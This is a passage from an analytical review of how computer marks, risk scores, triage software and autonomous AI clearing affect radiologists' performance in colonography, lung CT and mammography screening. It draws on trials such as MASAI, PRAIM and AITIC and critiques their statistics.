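The ten inexperienced readers were qualified radiologists who had never read a colonography and had prepared by studying a review article. With concurrent marks, their sensitivity for patients with polyps rose from 39.1% to 53.2%, below the 57.5% that experienced readers reached unaided. Their specificity fell from 94.1% to 88.0%, and average reading time fell from 11.2 minutes to 8.9.

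A reader can call a patient positive for the wrong reason, by reporting a harmless spot while missing the polyp. This happened about four times per inexperienced reader without the marks and about five times with them. The increase accounts for less than one of the eight extra patients detected per reader with the marks.

A more serious worry is that the readers improved with practice. All ten read the cases unaided first and with the marks two months later, so they had already read 107 colonographies by the second session. Boone and colleagues cite a training study in which novices needed 164 cases to match experienced readers. Some of the 14-point gain and of the time saved may therefore have come from experience. The fall in specificity suggests that the marks also had some effect, since practice alone should not have made readers raise more false alarms.

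Boone and colleagues suspect that the novices relied on the marks and paid less attention to the unmarked colon, which would also explain why they became faster while the experienced readers became slower. They estimate that second reading would have raised the novices' sensitivity by 16.6 points instead of 14.1. This estimate adds the experienced readers' difference between the two reading orders to the novices' gain. It assumes that the difference would be the same for both groups, which they call speculative. Novices might benefit more than that from searching before the marks appear, or less if their own search finds little.

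The readers who gain most from marks may also be the least likely to follow the prescribed reading order. Gleeson and colleagues warn that if trainees lose contact with their supervisors, those on call may base their reports on the software's output alone, even where the manufacturer has licensed it only for second reading.

### Marks first, then the rest of the colon

Checking only the software's marks would be much faster than second reading, but software built to find polyps may miss other lesions. Robinson, Halligan and colleagues (2011) note in *CT colonography* that developers had designed the software to find benign polyps in people without symptoms, and that it was unclear whether it could also find cancers. A cancer can be a large or flat mass, unlike a small round polyp.

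In *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, an Italian group (Regge, Iussich and colleagues, 2014) describes how it combined the two approaches. The software gives the radiologist two lists of marks, one for each position of the patient. The radiologist accepts or rejects each mark, then quickly goes through the two-dimensional slices without help, looking for masses and larger lesions in the unmarked colon. The radiologist can use the three-dimensional view to check doubtful spots.

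In this order, the radiologist finishes reviewing the marks before starting a separate search of the unmarked colon. Ordinary concurrent reading does not separate these two tasks, and second reading does them in the reverse order.

In the earlier model, the result depends on how many unmarked lesions the quick review recovers. In the worked example with independent errors, marks-only reading found 782 of 1,000 targets and second reading found 902. If the quick review recovered half of the unmarked targets that a full search would find, the hybrid would find 842. It would do better than unaided reading if the review recovered more than about 15% of those targets.

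Regge and colleagues report that in their preliminary work the hybrid was as accurate as second reading and took less time. Mascalchi and colleagues give its reading time as four minutes, with no loss of sensitivity or specificity for polyps of 6 mm or more, and compare it with the average of 30 minutes for a screening colonography. That comparison exaggerates the saving. The two figures come from different studies, and Halligan's experienced readers took about eight minutes unaided. The 6 mm limit also makes the task easier, because the Italian screening protocol requires radiologists to ignore anything smaller.

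The Italian readers were unusually well prepared. Each had to have reported at least 300 colonographies checked by colonoscopy, attended a three-day course and reached 90% sensitivity and specificity on a 30-case test. The software's manufacturer, im3D, partly funded the research, employed two of the researchers and had a third as a consultant.

Regge and colleagues later used the hybrid in a randomised screening trial, to which they planned to invite 20,000 people. The trial compares colonography with sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor examines the lower part of the bowel with a camera. Because every colonography follows the same reading order, the trial can show whether the hybrid works well enough for screening, but not whether second reading would have found more.

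### Lung nodules

For lung CT, Gleeson and colleagues found few comparisons between the two orders, and the results varied. Several studies reported faster reading but slightly poorer performance with concurrent marks than with second reading.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven studies in which the same radiologists read the same lung scans with and without marks. The lead researchers were Foti, Roos, Bogoni, Kozuka, Takaishi, Hsu and Murchison. The table gives the share of nodules found and the net share of missed nodules that the marks helped readers recover, which is calculated from the first figure.

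| Study | Order | Unaided | With marks | Missed nodules recovered | False reports per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foti, 2010 | Second | 73.6% | 85.7% | 46% | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Roos, 2010 | Second | 53% | 69% | 34% | 1.15 → 1.45 |
| Bogoni, 2012 | Second | 44% | 57% | 23% | 0.07 → 0.15 |
| Kozuka, 2020 | Second | 20.9% | 38% | 22% | 1.11 → 2.97 |
| Hsu, 2021 | Second | 64% | 82% | 50% | |
| Hsu, 2021 | Concurrent | 64% | 80% | 44% | |
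| Takaishi, 2020 | Concurrent | 72% | 84% | 43% | |
| Murchison, 2022 | Concurrent | 71.9% | 80.3% | 30% | 0.11 → 0.16 |

Only the two rows from Hsu's study compare the reading orders fairly, with the same six readers, 150 patients and software. Readers found two percentage points more of the 340 nodules with second reading than with concurrent reading, or about seven more each. This difference is close to the one in colonography and about as uncertain. The software also removed blood vessels from the image, which makes nodules easier to see, so the gain over unaided reading in both rows may not come from the marks alone.

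The other rows differ in too many ways to compare. The three oldest studies all tested second reading, and they include feature-based software that predates deep learning. Kozuka's two readers had one and five years of experience and faced more than six nodules per scan. Singh and colleagues also classify Murchison's study as concurrent reading in one place and second reading in another. If that study were moved to the second-reading group, the ranges for the two orders would still overlap almost completely.

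The effect on reading time is also unclear. In the three studies of second reading whose times Singh and colleagues combined, the marks added an average of 78 seconds per scan, with a confidence interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. Unaided readings took roughly two to four minutes, so 78 seconds would be a considerable delay. For concurrent reading, they combined only two studies and found an average saving of 11 seconds, with a confidence interval extending about eight minutes in either direction. Singh and colleagues suggest second reading where sensitivity matters most and concurrent reading where time matters most. Their pooled figures can't confirm this, though it is a reasonable guess.

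In Roos's study, the software left out any mark on a place the reader had already reported. This is a simple way to shorten second reading, because the reader has only new places to check.

### Extra nodules and extra false reports

Marks led to more false reports in four of the five studies that counted them, but the trade-off between true and false findings was still much better than in mammography. Readers gained about five true nodules for each extra false report in the studies by Bogoni and Roos, and slightly more than one in Kozuka's study. In the worked example, second reading in mammography led to 12 or 13 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

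The two exchanges aren't equivalent, because a nodule is usually not a cancer. Singh and colleagues note that lung screening programmes don't routinely report nodules smaller than 6 mm, which are very unlikely to be malignant. The marks raised detection most for nodules of about that size or smaller, by 16 percentage points, but they also raised it by 13.5 points for nodules of roughly 6 to 10 mm, which do matter to patients. Both figures are approximate because the studies divided the sizes at different points. None of the seven studies followed patients to see whether the extra detections led to earlier treatment.

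Less experienced readers seemed to gain more here too. Their sensitivity rose by 17 points on average across three studies, compared with 11 points for the senior readers in Hsu's study. However, the studies defined "junior" differently, and one counted a radiologist with eight years of experience among its less experienced readers.

### Marks from radiographers

Cues can come from people as well as software. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, radiographers, who normally operate the scanners, searched the scans first and recorded the nodules they found. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, Nair, Screaton and colleagues (2017) compared four radiologists' readings with and without these marks.

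The researchers called this concurrent reading, but the procedure was close to the Italian hybrid. The radiologist first accepted, rejected or corrected each of the radiographer's findings, then searched the scan for nodules the radiographer had missed. The radiographers had trained on up to 80 scans and reached at least 80% sensitivity in a test, and each had since read more than 100 scans from the trial.

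| Radiologist | Nodules found, alone → with marks | False reports per scan | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.9% → 90.4% | 0.31 → 0.37 | 12.4 → 8.6 |
| B | 79.8% → 98.2% | 0.47 → 1.38 | 8.8 → 6.2 |
| C | 62.2% → 84.5% | 0.06 → 0.21 | 7.0 → 6.9 |
| D | 89.2% → 90.1% | 0.48 → 0.42 | 8.3 → 7.0 |
| Average | 77.5% → 90.8% | 0.33 → 0.60 | 9.1 → 7.2 |

Individual results differed widely from the average. Radiologist D, the most sensitive when reading alone, gained almost nothing, as one would expect with few misses to correct. Radiologist B found nearly every nodule with the marks but made three times as many false reports, so some of that gain may come from a greater willingness to call things nodules.

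Radiologists rejected between none and 20% of the radiographer's findings as false, depending on the pair. Readers of mammograms rejected nearly all computer marks, including many correct ones. This difference supports the view that readers ignore marks largely because most are wrong, though radiologists may also be less willing to overrule a trained colleague than a computer.

The reference standard favours reading with marks because it relied on the readers' own findings, with no independent test of what was truly a nodule. A finding counted if both radiologists who read the scan agreed on it, or if one reported it and an expert confirmed it. When a radiographer found a nodule and the radiologist reading with the marks accepted it, that nodule could enter the reference standard and count as a miss for the colleague who had read the same scan alone. Nodules that everyone missed were not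 counted as misses. The rise from 77.5% to 90.8% is therefore probably overstated.

The time saving looks sounder, because the study design makes it possible to check for a practice effect. Radiologists A and B read alone for two months and then with marks, and saved 3.2 minutes per scan on average. C and D used the marks first and saved only 0.7 minutes. If all four got faster with practice, that would inflate the saving for A and B and reduce it for C and D by the same amount, so the overall average of 1.9 minutes would still be about right. With only four radiologists, though, the gap between the pairs may just as well come from individual differences. The radiologists also timed themselves to the nearest minute and left out up to 29% of their times.

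The saving is only in radiologists' time. A radiographer had to search the whole scan first, so total staff time per patient almost certainly rose. Clinics might still accept this where radiologists are scarce. Software could reduce the time radiographers spend. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review, reports that radiographers who used such software in a laboratory took a median of three to five minutes per scan.

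### Current software

Newer software has produced larger and more consistent time savings. In one study in the same systematic review, radiologists took a median of 86 seconds per scan with AI and 160 seconds without it. In another, they took an average of 98 seconds with AI and 132 without it. *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT* (2026) reports that average reading time for airway nodules fell from 84 to 62 seconds, while the share of nodules detected rose from 39.5% to 72.9%. *Strategies for sustainable lung cancer screening* (2026) reports time savings of up to 62% for chest CT.

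These studies compare reading with and without AI, so they provide little evidence about timing. Savings this large would be hard to achieve with second reading, because it adds work to an unaided reading. The savings must come from readers who use the output while they search, and these readers may be searching less.

The newer software also seems to help readers dismiss harmless findings, which older marks rarely did. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (2024), six American radiologists read one set of scans with and without AI, and six Japanese radiologists did the same with another set. Together, the sets contained 627 scans, 141 from patients with cancer. With AI, specificity for findings that call for action rose from 57% to 63% among the Americans and from 23% to 30% among the Japanese. The one-way rule for mammography would have prevented this improvement.

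*Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) describes a simulation that compared three roles for the same kind of software in lung screening. As an assistant, it helped the radiologist with every scan. As a backup, it sent a scan back to the radiologist when it had found something the radiologist had missed, which resembles second reading but spares the radiologist a second look at most scans. As a prescreener, it passed on only the scans it classified as positive. Only prescreening combined fewer recalls, higher specificity and a shorter average reading time than radiologists achieved without AI. Recalls fell from 22.1% to 20.8%, and the average reading time fell from 164 to 143 seconds. The other two roles still required a radiologist to read every scan.

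## Risk scores that sort images before people read them

In the lung screening simulation, the prescreener saved time because radiologists never saw the scans it classified as negative. Triage can also save time, or speed up treatment, while a person still reads every image. The software's score may determine how many people read an image, when they read it or what label they see with it. A reader who knows the score has received a cue before looking at the image, so the earlier four-workflow model's assumption that triage leaves the reader's search unchanged may not hold.

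### One reader or two

The main randomised evidence on sorting comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and reports results for the first 80,000 women. The mammography software Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

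Radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the image monitor from the start, so it was a concurrent cue. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious places, but radiologists used these marks only after reading the images without them, as in second-reader review. The researchers also told radiologists to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

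| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Marks available | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

The examinations read by only one person made up 92% of the total but contained only 36 of the 244 cancers found, so a second reader could have added few. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, using one reader for a random 92% of the women would have missed about 16 cancers. If second readers add the same proportion of cancers at every score, about 9%, using one reader for the women with scores of 1 to 9 missed only about three.

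Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 versus 83,231). Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time. The time saved may be somewhat less than 44%, because most of the omitted readings were of images that the software scored as low risk, and these are probably quick to read.

The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged as extra high risk, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. They also acted on information that the score did not include. Of the 440 recalls at scores of 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump.

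### Cancers that surfaced after screening

Reducing the number of readings would not be worthwhile if more cancers were diagnosed before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to see whether this happened.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
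|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its standard for non-inferiority.

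The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031), but it does not mean a matching drop in missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combining these counts with the sensitivities gives about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

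If screening had caught those 11 cancers and nothing else had changed, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%. The rest of the gain comes from additional cancers found at screening. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have harmed the woman. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 cancers still confined to the milk ducts with AI and 38 without, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous.

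The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Other countries may not get the same results with less experienced readers. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

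### Sorting, scores and marks in one package

MASAI compared screening without AI to a package of changes. In the AI group, most women had one reader instead of two, radiologists knew every score, marks appeared on the higher-risk images, and radiologists were instructed to favour recall at the highest scores. The trial can show whether the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

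The sorting clearly reduced the number of readings, but the additional cancers found are harder to explain. Removing a second reader cannot by itself help the remaining reader find more cancers, so something else in the intervention must have more than made up for the loss. The marks are an obvious candidate because they were available on images that contained 238 of the 244 cancers. In the Korean trial described earlier, breast radiologists found 17 more cancers after seeing marks, without any sorting.

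Knowing the score may also have helped. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed it to radiologists, expecting them to be less willing to recall women from a low-risk list and more willing to recall women from a high-risk one. At a score of 10, one examination in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 5,000 at scores of 1 to 7. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, putting most of the cancers in one list could improve detection in that list even without marks on the images.

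Separating these effects would take at least two more groups of women. In one, examinations would be sorted but shown without marks. In the other, marks would be shown and every examination would have two readers. The first group's results would still combine the effect of sorting with the effect of knowing the score, unless the radiologists read all examinations from a single list without scores.

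### A "normal" tag before reading and an alert after it

German screening clinics tested a different combination in an observational study called PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

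The software, made by the German company Vara, gave its cues at two times. It tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had called the examination normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert.

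The lack of a "normal" tag was therefore also a cue. In the AI group, radiologists found about 16 cancers per 1,000 untagged examinations and 0.13 per 1,000 tagged ones. A radiologist who opened an untagged image did not yet know whether an alert would follow, but knew that the software had not rated the image as very likely to be normal.

Alerts appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher proportion than with the older mammography marks. By comparison, radiologists in the study by Nishikawa and colleagues accepted only 29% of the correct marks.

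Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may overstate the benefit, because the other radiologist could have sent some of these women to the consensus conference. Radiologists who know that an alert will follow a mistake may also read less carefully, as the non-experts did in the study by Du-Crow and colleagues. But some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may have pointed to real cancers. The researchers plan to check these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

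### What the tag did to readers

The software analysed every examination, including those in the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer. This allows a rough comparison of tagged examinations read with and without the viewer.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI viewer used by at least one reader | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
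| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers in the tagged examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36, so the tag may have led them to miss about 16, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts. However, the difference between 20 and 36 could be due to chance (P is about 0.06 by a simple test), and the figures are not adjusted for differences between the radiologists.

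Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may prevent false recalls through automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. The unadjusted figures do not support this. Radiologists recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group than in the control group, and only about 1% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 2% in the control group.

Radiologists read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert category and 99 seconds for those in the alert category. But the researchers could measure reading time only in the AI group. Images that software classifies as normal with high confidence are probably quick to read anyway, so these figures don't show how much time the tag itself saved.

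### When readers choose their own group

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or the clinic's ordinary viewer, so the groups were not randomized. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer.

Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. The ordinary viewer could enlarge all four images at once, which the AI viewer could not do at first, and consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same software. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged "normal", compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a larger share of the examinations most likely to show cancer, which would make AI-supported reading seem to find fewer cancers.

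The researchers learned of this habit while collecting the data and changed their analysis. They estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI viewer for tagged and for untagged examinations. They then weighted each examination by the probability that it would have been in the other group.

Suppose one pair used the AI viewer for 80 of 100 tagged examinations. Each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other 20 a weight of 0.8, so both groups have a total weight of 16. If the same pair used it for 30 of 100 untagged examinations, each of those 30 gets a weight of 0.7 and each of the other 70 a weight of 0.3, so both groups have a total weight of 21. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations from this pair. Pairs that almost always or almost never used the AI viewer get little total weight, because they have few examinations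 in one of the two groups.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment by weighting, AI-supported reading found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This was one additional cancer per 1,000 women, including 0.6 per 1,000 confined to the milk ducts, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The AI group's recall rate was higher before adjustment and slightly lower afterward, so the claim that AI did not increase recalls depends on the weighting.

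To test the weighting, the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found almost none. Adding age, breast density and screening round to the adjustment did not change the gain in cancer detection.

However, the main adjustment distinguished only between tagged and untagged examinations, and untagged ones vary widely in risk. Of the untagged examinations, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group fell into the alert category. If the weighting did not remove that difference, the AI group still had slightly more cancers to find, and the 17.6% figure is a little too high. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara.

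### If nobody had read the tagged images

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the clinics had accepted every "normal" tag without anyone reading the images. They counted every tagged woman as cleared and kept the AI group's actual results for untagged examinations. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read.

The adjusted recall rate would have been 32.6 per 1,000 women, 15% lower than in the control group. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were found in tagged examinations, which radiologists would not have read.

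The simulation subtracts only the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. If the tag made them less careful, attentive readers would have found more. The control group's rate suggests a loss of about 36 cancers, which is still small beside the 204 found after alerts. Neither estimate of the loss includes cancers that everyone missed, which will emerge only with longer follow-up. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the untagged images just as they did in the study, even with no normal-looking ones in between. Clearing images without a reader also raises questions about safety and responsibility that a simulation cannot resolve.

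### Moving urgent scans up the queue

A patient with a blocked artery in the brain may lose function while the scan waits to be read, so the order in which a hospital reads scans can matter as much as the number of readers. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020) notes that many institutions still read scans in order of arrival and that doctors' urgency labels are often incomplete or ambiguous. Triage software checks scans for signs of an urgent condition and moves suspected cases up the queue or notifies a specialist.

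The FDA created a class for such software in February 2018, when it authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that flags possible strokes. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) bars software in this class from marking a location on the original image or removing a scan from the reading queue. The usual procedure continues alongside the software and remains the default for every scan. Manufacturers must test whether the software triages scans effectively, for example by shortening the time until someone reviews the prioritised ones.

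Under these limits, the cue applies to the whole scan and should affect only its place in the queue. MASAI combined sorting with marks, so its approach would not fit this class or the class for detection marks, which excludes triage.

Manufacturers still need FDA clearance for each new triage product. Harrison.ai had asked for a conditional exemption for triage software and three kinds of detection and diagnosis software. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA refused in a letter of April 1, 2026. The agency rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. It pointed out that nobody may know a patient's true diagnosis until after a wrong output has done harm.

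### The cost to everyone else in the queue

FDA lists two risks of changing the reading order. The software may fail to prioritise a scan that shows the condition, and its flags may delay the reading of other patients' scans. FDA scientists modelled the effect on waiting times in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024).

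In one example, a single radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes to read a scan and is busy 80% of the time. One scan in ten shows the urgent condition. The software flags 95% of these scans and 11% of the others, rates typical of FDA-cleared products. When a scan is flagged, the radiologist interrupts the reading of any unflagged scan to read it.

Without software, the average wait is the reading time multiplied by the busy share and divided by the idle share:

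10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes

The software flags 19.4% of scans, and reading them takes 15.5% of the radiologist's time. Since flagged scans wait only for each other, their average wait is 10 × 0.155 / 0.845, or about 2 minutes. The software changes the order of the work but not the amount, so the average wait over all scans is still 40 minutes, and the unflagged scans wait an average of 49 minutes.

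| | Scans per 1,000 | Average wait without software | Average wait with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present, flagged | 95 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Condition present, not flagged | 5 | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Condition absent, flagged | 99 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Condition absent, not flagged | 801 | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |

Patients with the condition wait 36 minutes less on average, which matches the result of Thompson and colleagues. But the five whose scans the software misses wait nine minutes longer than they would without it. Anyone among the 801 with a different urgent condition that the software doesn't look for also waits nine minutes longer.

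These delays grow when the software raises more false alarms. If it flagged 30% of the scans without the condition instead of 11%, unflagged scans would wait 61 minutes. The delays also grow with the workload. If the software kept its original accuracy but the radiologist were busy 90% of the time, unflagged scans would wait an average of 111 minutes, compared with 90 without the software. In a quiet department, the software has little effect on waiting times because few scans are waiting.

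The time saved in hospitals varies widely. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) reports that software for blocked brain arteries cut the time from the scan to notifying the treatment team by 22 minutes. In another deployment, the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. A fall that large suggests many scans had previously waited in a long backlog. Both figures cover only patients with the condition the software was designed to detect, so they don't show how much longer other patients waited.

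### Reading a scan that has no flag

A missing flag affects how long a scan waits and may also affect how carefully a radiologist reads it. In the queue example, the chance of the condition is 49% for a flagged scan and 0.6% for an unflagged one. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to expect nothing in an unflagged scan and may search it less thoroughly, as people do when targets are rare.

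There seem to be no published experiments on how a missing triage flag affects the reader. The closest clinical evidence comes from PRAIM's tagged examinations, but a "normal" tag is more explicit than a missing flag. Experiments with unmarked mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues suggest a similar effect, but differences between their groups of readers also weaken this evidence.

A simple calculation suggests that sensitive software would have little effect on how often the target condition is missed. Suppose the radiologist would miss 10% of scans with the condition without software, or 10 of the 100 in the queue example. If the miss rate triples to 30% for unflagged scans and stays the same for flagged ones, the total rises only to 11. If the rate for flagged scans halves instead of staying the same, the total falls to about six. In both cases, the five patients whose scans have no flag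 are worse off, because they wait longer and their condition is more likely to be missed.

The calculation covers only the condition that the software is designed to detect. If software for brain haemorrhage doesn't flag a scan, that isn't evidence about whether the patient has a tumour, but a radiologist may approach the scan as if it were probably normal. Radiologists could then miss more abnormalities in the 801 unflagged scans without the target condition.

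A flag may also be missing because the software did not work. FDA lists this among the risks of this class of device. In MASAI, the software failed to score 306 of 39,996 examinations, and these went to ordinary double reading under the protocol. If a hospital's queue shows only positive flags, a scan the software could not analyse looks the same as one it classified as negative, and both wait behind the flagged scans.

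## Images cleared by the machine alone

An unflagged scan in a triage queue waits longer, but a radiologist still reads it. Some software instead reports an image as normal without any reader. A clinic that works this way needs a rule-out threshold, the score below which the software clears an image. If an image with a tumour scores below the threshold, nobody reviews it afterwards who could find the tumour.

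### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, developers run the software on old images whose outcomes they know. Most normal images get low scores and most images with cancer get high ones, but the two groups overlap because some faint cancers score no higher than a healthy breast. With a very low threshold, the software clears few cancers but leaves many normal images for people to read. As the threshold rises, it clears more normal images and, eventually, more cancers.

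Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues tried several thresholds in a Swedish simulation published in 2020. They used data from 7,364 women, 547 of them with breast cancer, and gave the healthy women extra weight to match a real screening population. The last column of the table applies their percentages to 10,000 women, among whom screening would normally find 60 cancers.

| Share of women cleared | Share of screen-detected cancers cleared | 95% confidence interval | Cancers lost per 10,000 women |
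|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | | 0 |
| 70% | 0.3% | 0% to 4.3% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 2.6% | 1.1% to 5.4% | 1.6 |

Clearing the first 7,000 women misses about 0.2 cancers, and clearing the next 1,000 misses another 1.4. The percentages seem to represent only one cancer at the 70% threshold and nine at 80%, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the last images a clinic adds to the cleared group are generally the riskiest in it.

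Dembrower and colleagues counted losses only among cancers that screening found. An earlier simulation, *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, used outcomes from a regional tumour registry, which can also include cancers that radiologists missed.

A clinic also has to watch two different error rates, the share of all targets that the software clears and the share of cleared images that contain a target. They are related by

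targets per cleared image = *p* × *m* / *c*

where *p* is the share of images with a target, *m* the share of those that the software clears, and *c* the share of all images that it clears. When targets are rare, the result is tiny even if *m* is large.

An Indian study of about a million chest X-rays is an extreme case. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reconstructed its counts from the published accuracy figures. The software cleared 99.8% of the X-rays, including a third of the 3,033 abnormal ones. Only one in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal, because so few were abnormal to begin with.

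### Referring uncertain cases

A single score doesn't show how sure the software is. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed that software decide only the mammograms it can assess with high certainty and refer the rest to a radiologist. In their test on past examinations, the software could handle 60.7% automatically. Together, the software and radiologists reached a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 93.8%, according to Hospital Healthcare. The software was designed to clear normal mammograms and to check for cancers after the radiologist's reading. Vara's software had the same two functions in PRAIM, the German study, but a radiologist still read every image.

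In 2025, a Dutch group led by Sarah Verboom tested software that estimated both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. Two radiologists read the uncertain examinations, and the software classified the others using the probability alone, according to RSNA. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that this cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the recall or cancer detection rates.

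In that design, the software can also recall a woman without a reader. A Danish simulation, *An artificial intelligence based mammography screening protocol*, did the same with two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 10. The software cleared scores below 5 and recalled women who scored above the higher threshold, and two radiologists read everything in between. If the software recalls a healthy woman, further tests will usually correct the error, but a woman with cancer whose mammogram it clears is sent home without those tests.

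Like PRAIM's simulated clearing, these studies couldn't show how radiologists would perform once the easy images had gone.

### The Córdoba trial

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested clearing examinations by AI alone in the Spanish screening programme that had earlier introduced concurrent marks. Their AITIC trial included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024, and applied two strategies to every examination. In one, two radiologists read the examination without AI. In the other, Transpara scored it from 1 to 10 and cleared it if the score was 7 or lower; otherwise, two radiologists read it with AI support. The counts below are from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

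| | Double reading without AI | Clearing, then double reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6% and raised cancer detection by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But recalls rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and even the low end of that interval is above the trial's non-inferiority margin of a 5% relative increase. Allegretto wrote in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall was non-inferior, which contradicts the trial's abstract.

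Based on the percentages in the table, the AI strategy found 30 extra cancers and recalled about 190 more healthy women, or about six per extra cancer. That is about half the ratio for second reading in the earlier worked example. Some of the extra cancers may never have become dangerous, since the AI strategy found 35% more cancers confined to the milk ducts and only 10% more invasive ones.

### Eleven cancers in the cleared group

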